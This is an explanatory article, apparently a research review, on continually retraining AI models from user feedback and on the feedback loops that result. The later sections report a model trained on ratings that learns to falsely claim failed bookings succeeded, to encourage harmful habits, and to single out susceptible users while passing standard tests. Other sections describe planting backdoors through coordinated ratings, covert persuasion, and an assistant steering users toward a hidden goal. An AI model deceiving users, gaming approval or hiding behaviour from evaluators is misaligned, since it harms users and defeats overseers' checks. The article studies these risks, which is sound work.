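Cursor's retraining cycles were shorter than those of some recommenders. The table compares the intervals companies have reported and the reactions each model learns from.

| Model | Interval between updates | Reactions used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Monolith, rows for users and items | a few minutes | clicks and other actions |
| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | suggestions accepted or rejected |
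| Cursor Composer | 5 hours at the fastest | edits and other signs of satisfaction |
| Monolith, shared network | 1 day | clicks and other actions |
| LinkedIn's feed model | 1 day | time on a post, likes, comments, shares |
| ChatGPT's everyday model | 36 days on average in 2026 | thumbs ratings, among many other signals |

Composer's full set of weights could therefore change more often than Monolith's shared network. Updating it that often is difficult because Composer 2 has a trillion parameters and takes up about a terabyte. Dzhulgakov explained that many of the weights don't change in a training step, so Cursor can send only the differences, which may be a twentieth of the model's size, or about 50 gigabytes. An update usually reaches distant data centres in under a minute, and swapping the weights interrupts service for perhaps 30 seconds. Cursor developed this method for training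 in simulations and, according to Cassano, also uses it for live retraining.

Retraining Tab and Composer on live use took suitable feedback as well as engineering, and programmers provide a lot of feedback as they work. They either accept a Tab suggestion or don't, usually within seconds, and they react to Composer's proposed edits within an hour. Meta AI's users, by contrast, seldom give hearts, which require them to press and hold the message first.

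Programmers' reactions also carry more information than most. Someone who keeps an edit will usually have to run the code and build on it, so they have a fair chance of noticing bad work and removing it. Their decision to keep or delete code is closer to a judgement of the work than a heart is, although they may keep code without reading it or delete good code because the plan has changed. Cursor also owns the editor, so it can see what happens to the code after the model has finished.

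These conditions may not last even in coding. As agents take on longer tasks, they may return to the user only every few hours, and Cassano expects Cursor will have to lengthen the update interval again. Jackson and colleagues think the feedback will become rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work instead of a single edit.

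## Why is a general-purpose assistant harder to retrain every day?

People who ask an assistant about a tax form, a rash or a wedding speech give its developer much less feedback to train on than programmers give Cursor. To retrain the assistant every day, the developer would have to work out from conversations which replies were good, train the model on them without damaging its other abilities, and stop hostile users from manipulating the training.

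### Rare and ambiguous reactions

A recommender gets a usable record each time someone watches or skips a video. An assistant rarely gets ratings, such as the hearts on Meta's chatbot, so most of the evidence about its reply is in what the user types next. That message can be hard to interpret because it can correct a fact, point out that the answer is longer than requested, ask for a cooking analogy, and request an unrelated poem all at once.

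*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits such messages into separate comments and sorts them by how widely each should apply. Let V(x) be the set of answers that fully satisfy a request x, and V(x; c) the subset that also satisfies a comment c.

- A comment is a fix if V(x; c) = V(x). Every good answer has to satisfy it, so the model should learn it as a default. The factual correction is a fix.
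- A comment is a refinement if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty. The kitchen analogy suits this user, but plenty of good answers lack one.
- Anything else, such as the poem or a vague remark, offers no reliable lesson about the original answer.

Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, sorted the comments in a set of real conversations this way, classing 19.4% as fixes, 42.9% as refinements, and the remaining 37.7% as offering no reliable lesson. By that count, about four-fifths of the comments should not change how the model answers everyone.

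Another model judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, well supported and possible to act on. The feedback met all four conditions in 50.4% of tasks from real conversations and 97.0% of those with simulated users. The real conversations came from a dataset that researchers had already selected for feedback, so the rate in ordinary chats is probably lower. Much of the research on this kind of learning uses simulated users or automatic checks, so its results may be too optimistic.

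Li and colleagues trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. They trained one on the fixes and the other to review a finished answer and either leave it alone or suggest a refinement. With simulated feedback, the average score on new requests rose from 49.2 to 55.9 out of 100 for Qwen3-8B, and from 49.8 to 53.2 for Ministral3-14B. A single adapter trained on both fixes and refinements raised Ministral's score to only 51.1.

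The gains from real conversations were smaller. Ministral improved by 3.8 points on an instruction-following test and 2.5 on a test of general answers, and lost 0.1 on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Its win rate against the answers users originally received rose by about one point. These results come from training on a fixed set of logs, so they show that user comments contain useful lessons, but not what happens after weeks of daily updates.

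### Thanks for failed work

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested repeated updates on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each simulated day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted. Each night, Kongsilp trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran this experiment 127 times with different judges, and most runs simulated between 14 days and a year.

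The first tasks were purchases in a simulated online shop. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the smaller model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week, and it was still 61 at the end of the one year-long run. When the model judged its own work using the user's comments, the average score in the year-long runs peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge attempts from the user's reaction. Its second version ruined three of five runs on the first night by counting one to three polite goodbyes as praise. In one case, the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left after the model being trained had bought nothing. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the runs with a perfect judge.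 By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct.

The stricter judge accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the perfect judge. The shortage of lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp is unsure, because some earlier runs with even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks.

In a customer service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked, and one warmly thanked it for cancelling flights it hadn't cancelled. The judge interpreted such reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The table gives the larger model's success rates before and after 30 days. The model practiced on airline and retail requests, while telecom requests appeared only in the tests.

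| Type of request | Trained on true outcomes | Trained on customers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 28% to 35% | 25% to 2% |
| Retail | 11% to 6% | 11% to 3% |
| Telecom (no practice) | 32% to 10% | 33% to 8% |

These models are tiny by current standards, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. A large assistant could also learn from millions of people at once, so one misread goodbye would matter far less. But a larger sample only cancels out random errors. If most people thank an assistant for wrong tax advice, a million thank-you messages will push the model towards that advice more reliably than ten would.

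The opposite error happens too. Some of the airline requests broke the company's rules, so it was right to refuse them. Real customers may well resent a correct refusal, and Meta's users rarely rewarded one.

### Late outcomes

Evidence of whether advice was good often appears long after the conversation. For example, a tax office may reject a return months later. Monolith can learn from a late purchase because it happens in the same app, but an assistant's developer usually never finds out that the return was rejected. Kongsilp proposes learning from what people do, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, and acknowledges that this information would arrive late.

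By the time it comes, the model will have changed, and the old conversation will no longer be on-policy data. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Their system stores each conversation and trains an adapter on it several times while the model stays in service. With one training algorithm, performance improved as they let the system reuse conversations for up to 25 updates. At 50 updates, training became unstable and performance collapsed, though the best algorithm could handle that many.

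At Composer's fastest pace of one update every five hours, 25 updates take a little over five days. The limit will differ between models and batch sizes, but feedback that takes months to arrive would far exceed it. A developer could still use such feedback in an ordinary release.

Training a model while it is in use can work well when feedback is immediate and reliable. Fallah and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 100 scenarios in which it had to follow several complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, adapting its tactics as Qwen3 improved. Qwen3 followed the rules in 27.2% of cases without training, 24.1% with earlier examples in its input, and 75.2% when its adapter was updated. An automatic check decided whether each reply had followed the rules, so nobody had to interpret a user's reaction.

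### Catastrophic forgetting

A language model uses the same weights to answer questions about tax, write poems and fix code, so an update meant to improve one of these tasks can make it worse at the others, even if the new information is correct. Monolith, by contrast, has a separate row for each user and item.

A little calculus shows when this happens. Let L_new be the model's error on the new lesson and L_old its error on something it could already do. Training moves the weights a small step, of size η, in the direction that reduces L_new fastest. The resulting change in the old error is approximately

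change in L_old ≈ −η × (∇L_old · ∇L_new),

where each ∇ stands for the direction in which that error rises fastest. If the two directions broadly agree, the product in brackets is positive and the old error falls too. If they conflict, the product is negative and the old ability gets worse. Nothing in the new lesson corrects this, because the training data contains no examples of the old task.

Kongsilp's results with true outcomes may be an example. All the lessons were correct, but about three-quarters of them came from airline requests, where the small models succeeded most often. Success on airline requests rose, while success on telecom requests fell from 32% to 10%. The tests were small and only three runs used the larger model, but telecom scores fell in all six runs across both model sizes. An assistant retrained on each day's requests would have similarly unbalanced training data,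 since some subjects are far more popular than others.

Making models bigger may not reduce forgetting. Fallah and colleagues cite a study in which larger language models forgot more during continued training. The usual remedies are to mix old data with the new, as Netflix does in its daily updates, or to put the changes in an adapter and leave the main weights unchanged.

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had some success with on-policy training. Their models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, played two simple puzzle games without knowing the rules. After a set of games, the model wrote notes on what seemed to work. Training then made the model play without the notes as it would have played with them, by reducing

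the average over each word of KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_teacher(· | e, x) ).

Here x is the game so far and e is the notes. π_θ gives the next-word probabilities of the model being trained, and π_teacher gives those of a frozen copy that can read the notes. KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. The data is on-policy because the model being trained writes the replies on which the two are compared.

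In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a small grid without falling into a hole, the smallest model reached the goal in 7.3% of games. This rose to 23.8% when the model read its own notes and to 31.1% after it trained on them. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 7.5% to 18.2% with notes and 21.4% after training. Training on raw records of the games barely helped (7.8%). The smallest model gained less from a bigger model's notes than from its own.

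Dong and colleagues also tested the smallest model on instructions unrelated to the games. It kept nearly all of its original ability, whereas an off-policy version trained to copy replies from the model with the notes got steadily worse. This is encouraging, but one unrelated test covers very little of what people ask an assistant to do. The games also show the result of every move, so they avoid the problem of ambiguous reactions.

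Google has tried changing the model's design. Its Nested Learning approach, published in November 2025, combines layers that change quickly to absorb new information with layers that change slowly to preserve old knowledge. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the training data, and Google's tests didn't show whether HOPE could learn new skills in real use.

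### Malicious users

If conversations change the weights, anyone who can open an account can try to change them. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks how a developer could stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

Suppose an assistant learns from a million ratings a day and an attacker supplies 1,000 of them. That is 0.1%, too little to affect most answers. But if the attacker's prompts all name the same obscure piece of software, and the ratings reward the assistant for recommending an unsafe setting, those 1,000 ratings could be all the evidence the model receives about that software. The assistant could then learn to recommend the setting, and an average over all users wouldn't reveal the change.

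Kongsilp's shop runs show that a few bad examples can do a lot of damage when there are few good ones, even when no one is attacking the system. Seven of the runs that relied on users' reactions trained on a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3.

Hostile conversations can still be useful for training if the user doesn't control the reward. In the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, training the model on attempts to manipulate it made it harder to manipulate, because the automatic check scored the replies. This method requires rules that a program can check, and it's hard to write a program that checks, say, whether an account of a political dispute is fair.

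### Separate weights for each user

A developer could instead give each user separate weights. Training on one user's data would then leave everyone else's assistant unchanged, and an attacker could damage only their own.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this much cheaper than copying the whole model. It freezes a table of weights W and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + B × A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If the rank is 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, A and B contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W.

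As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an assistant has 128 tables of this size, adds an adapter to each, and stores every number in 2 bytes. One user's adapter takes up

128 × 65,536 × 2 bytes ≈ 17 megabytes,

about as much as a short phone video. For 100 million users, the total is

100,000,000 × 17 megabytes ≈ 1.7 petabytes,

or roughly 1,700 times the size of Composer 2. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing it would cost about $34,000 a month. A bigger model might need adapters ten times as large, and the developer would want backups, but a company with 100 million users could easily afford the storage.

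Training the adapters would cost far more. A night's training for one of Kongsilp's smallest models typically took about two minutes on one graphics chip, which it shared with another run. Doing the same for 100 million users every day would occupy about 70,000 chips around the clock. An assistant people would want to use is hundreds of times larger. Kongsilp proposes training small models on users' phones and computers.

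Serving separate weights is also less efficient. To produce each word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve thousands of conversations if they all use the same weights. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, makes full use of its hardware only when generating more than 2,400 responses at once. A person with a fully separate copy of such a model might use the hardware less than a hundredth as efficiently. Patel concludes that big companies, whose staff and software agents send enough requests at once to use the hardware efficiently, will be able to afford their own versions long before individuals can.

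Adapters avoid most of this penalty because all users still share the main weights, but an adapter can change the model only to a limited extent. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note that can correct a recipe in a cookbook but can't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

Separate weights also leave each model with less feedback. One person may give an assistant only a few clear verdicts a week, and Kongsilp's models got worse on two correct lessons a day. Pooling people's feedback solves that, but it brings back the risk of one person's lessons affecting everyone else. A narrower product is a possible compromise. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) argues that continual learning costs more the more general a model is. O'Neill and Partridge work for Baseten, which sells services for running models, so they have a commercial interest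 in companies using many specialised models.

### Shared notes and frozen weights

Keeping the weights fixed and storing lessons as text avoids some of these problems. ChatGPT's memory keeps each person's facts separate, but notes can also be shared, so that what an agent learns from one customer can help it serve the next. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a shared store of notes, which their company sells, on 97 banking tasks. Agents attempted each task four times and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, an agent wrote a rule for handling similar situations in future.

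Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without the shared notes. This rose to 10.3% when the feedback was only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also included the correct actions after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Each model also did better with notes written by the other, so a company could keep its notes when it changed models.

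The feedback in this experiment was always right, but real customers' feedback wouldn't be. The lessons also seem to have helped mainly when the same task came up again. When the agents first attempted the later tasks, the store already contained rules from most of the earlier ones, yet first attempts overall succeeded no more often than without notes. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that on new requests, all four memory systems they tested lowered both models' average scores, while their own adapters raised them.

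Notes therefore suit a bank whose customers keep bringing the same problems. The evidence that notes improve an assistant's general skill is much weaker. In the puzzle games, training the model on the notes worked better than having it read them.

### Does an assistant need to learn every day?

Patel (2025) calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". His human editors improve by noticing small things about what his audience likes, while a language model loses most of what it learned about his style when a session ends. He compares relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and write instructions for the next. No set of instructions would let a new student play well at the first attempt. Even if AI progress stopped, he thinks companies would automate many tasks but less than a quarter of white-collar jobs.

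In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that developers were spending heavily to teach models skills such as using a web browser or Excel. This would make little sense if they were close to a system that could learn on the job as people do.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagrees. Transformer quotes him calling continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people. He expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, also thinks models could transform the economy without continual learning. A user could give the model a collection of edited examples, and a developer could combine memory, adapters and occasional fine-tuning. He points out that companies spend years training employees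 but have put nothing like that effort into adapting a model to one job.

The experiments support parts of both positions. Tablan and colleagues got large gains from notes, as Lambert and Mowshowitz would expect, but mostly on repeated tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's essay, thinks reinforcement learning can resemble the way people learn on the job, but that models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples. He regards these as differences of degree that are already shrinking. Kongsilp's models had both problems. Their performance declined when they judged their own work and faded when correct lessons were scarce.

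Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make a stronger claim in *Position*, a paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They argue that a deployed system should never stop learning if the world is too complex for it to find a perfect strategy and it keeps receiving a reward that measures how well it is doing. The world will keep changing, partly because of the system's own actions, so a fixed model will perform worse than it could have if it had kept learning.

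One example is Lyft, which in 2021 began using the results of live matches to update its system for matching drivers with passengers. The company estimated that this brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor's Tab model is another example. Both systems have a reward that arrives quickly and measures something the company cares about.

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where such a reward "exists and can be trusted". Recommenders and code suggestions meet that condition reasonably well, but few conversations with a general-purpose assistant do. They also want the system itself to decide when and how to update, because human judgement limits what it can learn. Composer's history is a reason to be cautious about giving a system that control, since staff had to correct the reward when the model was learning to avoid difficult edits.

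### Forecasts for 2026 and after

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel had given even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to Patel's essay that his own date was the end of 2028. He expected gradual change, with developers fine-tuning their models on work data every week, then every day, before finding a better method.

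In August 2026, Patel predicted what would happen "by the time continual learning works", so he didn't think it worked yet. He expects the main model to learn every day from millions of sessions. Developers would then have a reason to release their best models sooner, because a model that only their own staff can use learns from far fewer people. They might offer discounts to companies that allow training on their sessions and withhold the best models from those that refuse. Switching assistants would become like replacing an employee who has spent months learning the business.

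Whether Douglas was right depends partly on what counts as learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts updates to stored information as well as to weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now treats continual learning largely as managing what a model reads. By this broader definition, ChatGPT's rebuilt memory at least partly fulfills Douglas's forecast.

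The forecast looks wrong for general-purpose assistants under the narrower standard, which counts only lasting changes to the weights. As of early December 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appears to have announced an assistant whose weights are continually updated between releases by learning from ordinary users. They may have such systems in private. The closest public example is Cursor's Composer in March, but it was only for coding.

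## Does a shorter update cycle strengthen the feedback loop?

If assistants start learning from everyone every day, as Patel expects, users and models will influence each other in many more rounds. ChatGPT's everyday model, which changed nine times between February and November 2026, would have changed almost 290 times with daily updates.

The worry is that each round of feedback builds on the last. Suppose someone complains to an assistant about their sister, gets an agreeable answer, and becomes more confident that they're right. They give the answer a thumbs-up, and the next version is slightly more agreeable. That version makes them even more confident, and they reward it again. This could happen twelve times a year with monthly releases, or about 1,750 times with an update every five hours.

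This argument assumes that people change as quickly as the model does. It also assumes that training rewards agreement.

### When a model changes its own data

Ordinary machine learning treats training data as a record of a world that the model doesn't affect. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt published a theory of what happens when the model does affect it, which they called performative prediction. Let θ be the model's weights and D(θ) the data that people produce while that model is in service. Each retraining picks the weights with the lowest average error on the latest data:

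θ_next = the θ′ that minimizes the average error ℓ(z; θ′) over examples z from D(θ).

If people's behaviour depends on the model, the new weights produce new data, which call for new weights, and so on. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition under which this process settles on one model:

ε < γ / β

- ε is people's sensitivity to the model. If the weights move by some distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance.
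- γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the weights move away from their best values. A high γ pins the best weights down firmly.
- β limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the weights or the data change.

If two versions of the model differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. Retraining on those two sets of data gives weights that differ by at most β/γ times the difference in the data. The gap between successive versions is therefore multiplied by at most εβ/γ at each retraining, and it shrinks towards zero if that factor is below 1.

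Suppose a video app predicts how many minutes a person will watch each day and queues up that much video. The person watches 10 minutes plus half of the queue, so ε is 0.5. With squared error, a common choice of ℓ, γ and β are equal and the threshold for ε is 1. Starting from zero, the predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. If the person instead watched 10 minutes plus 1.2 times the queue, the predictions would start at 10, 22 and 36.4 and keep growing.

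The system can settle into a bad outcome. In the first case, the app ends up predicting 20 minutes perfectly, but the person watches twice as much as they would have with an empty queue. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) criticizes the whole framework on these grounds, since success in it means having a highly predictable population. The guarantee also no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails, and neural networks generally don't have the neatly curved error that γ requires.

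The condition measures time in rounds rather than days or minutes, and each round is one deployment of a new model to users. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, points out that updating a model's weights doesn't change people's behaviour until the developer deploys them. If a company trained its model every minute but released it once a month, its users would get only twelve new models a year.

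### A toy model of people who change slowly

The basic theory assumes that people have reacted fully to one model before the next arrives. A toy model with invented numbers shows what happens when they haven't. Let u be how far a person's taste has moved from where it would otherwise be, and x how far the model leans in the same direction. Each day the person moves a fraction r of the way towards the model:

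new u = u + r(x − u).

Each retraining sets x to 1.2u, so the new model leans 20% further than the person does. If n days pass between retrainings, u is multiplied each time by

1 + 0.2 × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ).

If the person reacts fully within a day (r = 1), 30 daily retrainings multiply the original deviation by 1.2³⁰, or about 237, which is the runaway loop that people fear. Two retrainings 15 days apart multiply it by only 1.2² = 1.44, because the person adapts to each model on the first day and then doesn't change until the next retraining.

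But if the person moves only a fifteenth of the way each day, daily retraining multiplies the deviation by 1.49 and the slower schedule by 1.27. The person has changed by little more than 1% since yesterday, so each new model has little change to amplify. Retraining every few minutes would raise the daily multiplier of 1.49 only to about 1.51.

The table also includes a case in which each retraining sets x to 0.8u, perhaps because the training data include material that counteracts the drift. The deviation then shrinks, and more frequent retraining makes it shrink sooner.

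| Model's lean after retraining | Share of the gap the person closes each day | Deviation after 30 daily retrainings | Deviation after two retrainings, 15 days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2u | all of it | × 237 | × 1.44 |
| 1.2u | one-fifteenth | × 1.49 | × 1.27 |
| 0.8u | all of it | × 0.001 | × 0.64 |
| 0.8u | one-fifteenth | × 0.67 | × 0.76 |

Slow human change offers less protection over longer periods. Suppose the same slow person uses an assistant for 360 days. If the model leans 1.2u, the deviation grows by a factor of about 5.4 with an update every 36 days, ChatGPT's average in 2026, and by a factor of 118 with daily updates. The release schedule slows the loop because this person closes more than 90% of the gap within 36 days and then changes little until the next release. For someone ten times slower, the factors are 1.52 and 1.62, so the schedule barely matters.

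A shorter update cycle strengthens the feedback loop a lot only while the interval between updates is longer than the time people take to change. Going from monthly to daily updates might matter a great deal for someone's taste in songs but hardly at all, at least within a year, for their religious or political convictions. The toy model has no upper limit and leaves out other influences on the person, so its large numbers indicate the direction of the effect but don't predict its size.

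*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) also analyses people who react gradually. If the effects of earlier models linger and add to those of the current one, the condition for settling down can become stricter. In one example, ε must be below 0.5, whereas the original theory allows any value below 1.

Another simulation modelled loan applicants who adjust their details to satisfy a bank's model. It used 18,357 applicants from a public credit dataset, and three copies of this population responded to each new model at different speeds. Retraining every round always reached a stable result in less time. Waiting three rounds between retrainings, so that all three copies could catch up, took fewer retrainings when people's reactions were weak or moderate. These results apply to a feedback loop that settles, which is the favourable case for frequent updates.

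### Training that damps the loop

A developer can also make a fast loop more stable by changing the training data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining settles in a wider range of cases if it also uses data collected under earlier versions of the model. Netflix mixes older data into its daily updates to prevent forgetting, and may get some of this stability too.

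Training on old data helps more with some loops than with others. In the toy model with r = 1, suppose each retraining overcorrects, setting x to −1.2u. The deviation then changes sign each round and grows, but training on the average of the last two rounds makes it shrink toward zero. If each retraining instead pushes in the same direction as the existing deviation, setting x to 1.2u, averaging only slows the growth, from 20% a round to about 13%. Sycophancy would be a loop of the second kind.

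Online training also has a stability guarantee. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo about "no-regret" methods, whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer trains with such a method and then picks at random among all the versions it has deployed, the mixture is close to stable, however strongly people react. Stability again means only that no other fixed model would have had a lower error on the behaviour that resulted, and the individual versions can keep changing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the analysis to people who respond to the whole history of models.

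### Repeated training on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on repeated training that started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version and gave it the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

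Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users wanted encouragement for a destructive habit such as drug use, and the model learned to give it.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in that second setting reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An A/B test that averaged over all users would probably also have missed the problem.

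Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

The experiment tests only half of the loop. The model changed from round to round, but the simulated users didn't, because the researchers generated their situations and characters in advance. The results show that a model can find and exploit people who reward bad behaviour, but not that its replies make more people do so. The compounding argument depends on this second effect. The simulated users were themselves models, with instructions that determined what they would like. The larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour, but all these models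 are far weaker than current assistants.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains part of the mechanism. It shows mathematically that, to a first approximation, whether training on the scores makes replies that endorse the user's belief more or less common depends on whether those replies score higher on average than replies that don't. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

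This kind of drift can build up even if users never change. Suppose half of a model's replies endorse the user, and each update multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.1. The share of endorsing replies is 55% after two updates and 95% after 30. But a monthly update can include as much training as 30 daily ones, and it would then raise the share by about as much. The drift here depends on the total amount of training on approval, not the number of updates.

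User approval isn't the only source of sycophancy, and may not be the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. When the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after training on preferences. The preference stage raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which preference tuning amplified sycophancy.

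Neither result shows what live retraining would do. Yang and colleagues tested models that had gone through one preference stage, while a daily cycle would repeat that stage hundreds of times a year. A small increase per stage could add up to a large one over that period.

### What weeks of exposure do to people

The other half of the loop is the effect on users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults. Some had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views. Others talked to a neutral or a challenging version, or to no AI.

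People who used the sycophantic version moved closer to treating AI as an alternative to friends and family for advice than the neutral group did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers found no significant difference in time spent with other people, in intellectual humility, or in how well participants felt other people understood them.

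These effects are small, and most didn't grow. The change in where people would look for advice appeared early and persisted. Among the measures from individual conversations, only people's sense that the AI understood them rose over the three weeks. It rose faster with the sycophantic version, even though that version had no memory of earlier conversations.

In a separate part of the research, another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. This suggests how approval could feed back into training, since a developer who trained on such choices would get a more sycophantic model. But the researchers kept the model fixed, so they measured exposure and preference separately and did not test the full feedback loop.

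A longer experiment gives more reason to doubt that small influences compound. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

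The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In a comparison group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert influence was building up. The weekly estimates stayed between −0.020 and 0.023, and none was distinguishable from zero.

The subject seldom came up, which is part of the explanation. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it do so. But rarity isn't the full explanation. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings encountered more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and the effect on them was no larger.

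A chatbot's effect on attitudes appears to fade, which would weaken a loop of this kind. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or stayed balanced. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, but three weeks later the shift was 0.101. If about 40% of an effect fades in three weeks, the next model has less of a deviation to amplify. In the toy model, such fading could turn growth into decline.

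People also noticed the covert persuasion. They rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't use it measurably less during the study. When the researchers scored replies with a model trained to predict what users prefer, covertly persuasive replies scored higher than openly persuasive ones. Training on approval would therefore tend to discourage open persuasion, the kind that worked.

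Still, the assistant in Velez and colleagues' experiment pushed against people's views, while a model trained on approval would push in the direction people already lean, where it should meet less resistance. The researchers also used only a prompt, on one issue, and never retrained the model on participants' reactions. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily and secretly change its users' minds on a subject they rarely discuss, but weaker evidence about an assistant that keeps telling people they are right.

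### Loops that tighten without retraining

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that assistants may form tighter feedback loops than social media feeds. A feed selects from existing posts, but an assistant can write a new argument that answers the user's latest objection. It can also infer a person's fears from what they type, remember them, and draw on them in other parts of that person's life, because people use the same assistant for work, shopping and relationships.

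In the tests of memory and sycophancy, a remembered belief could shape the next conversation. This can happen whether the next release is a day or a year away. In the toy model's terms, memory can reset x for one person almost at once. Keeping the weights fixed would therefore not prevent a feedback loop through memory, and retraining them daily might add little to it.

The paper is a position paper that presents the tighter loop as a hypothesis. In its most detailed scenario, agreeable replies lead someone to return and disclose more, and the assistant builds a revealing picture of them, then uses it to steer them in pursuit of a hidden objective. Li, Jiang and Liu state that the studies they cite don't establish the whole sequence. They also describe a four-week experiment on chatbot use by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned types of chatbot and conversation had no significant effects.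 People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly.

That caution is justified. There is evidence for some of the links, namely that memory can increase agreement and that agreement can slightly change where people look for advice. But this evidence comes from different experiments with different people. Multiplying the effects together would assume that each effect occurs at full strength in the same person at the same time.

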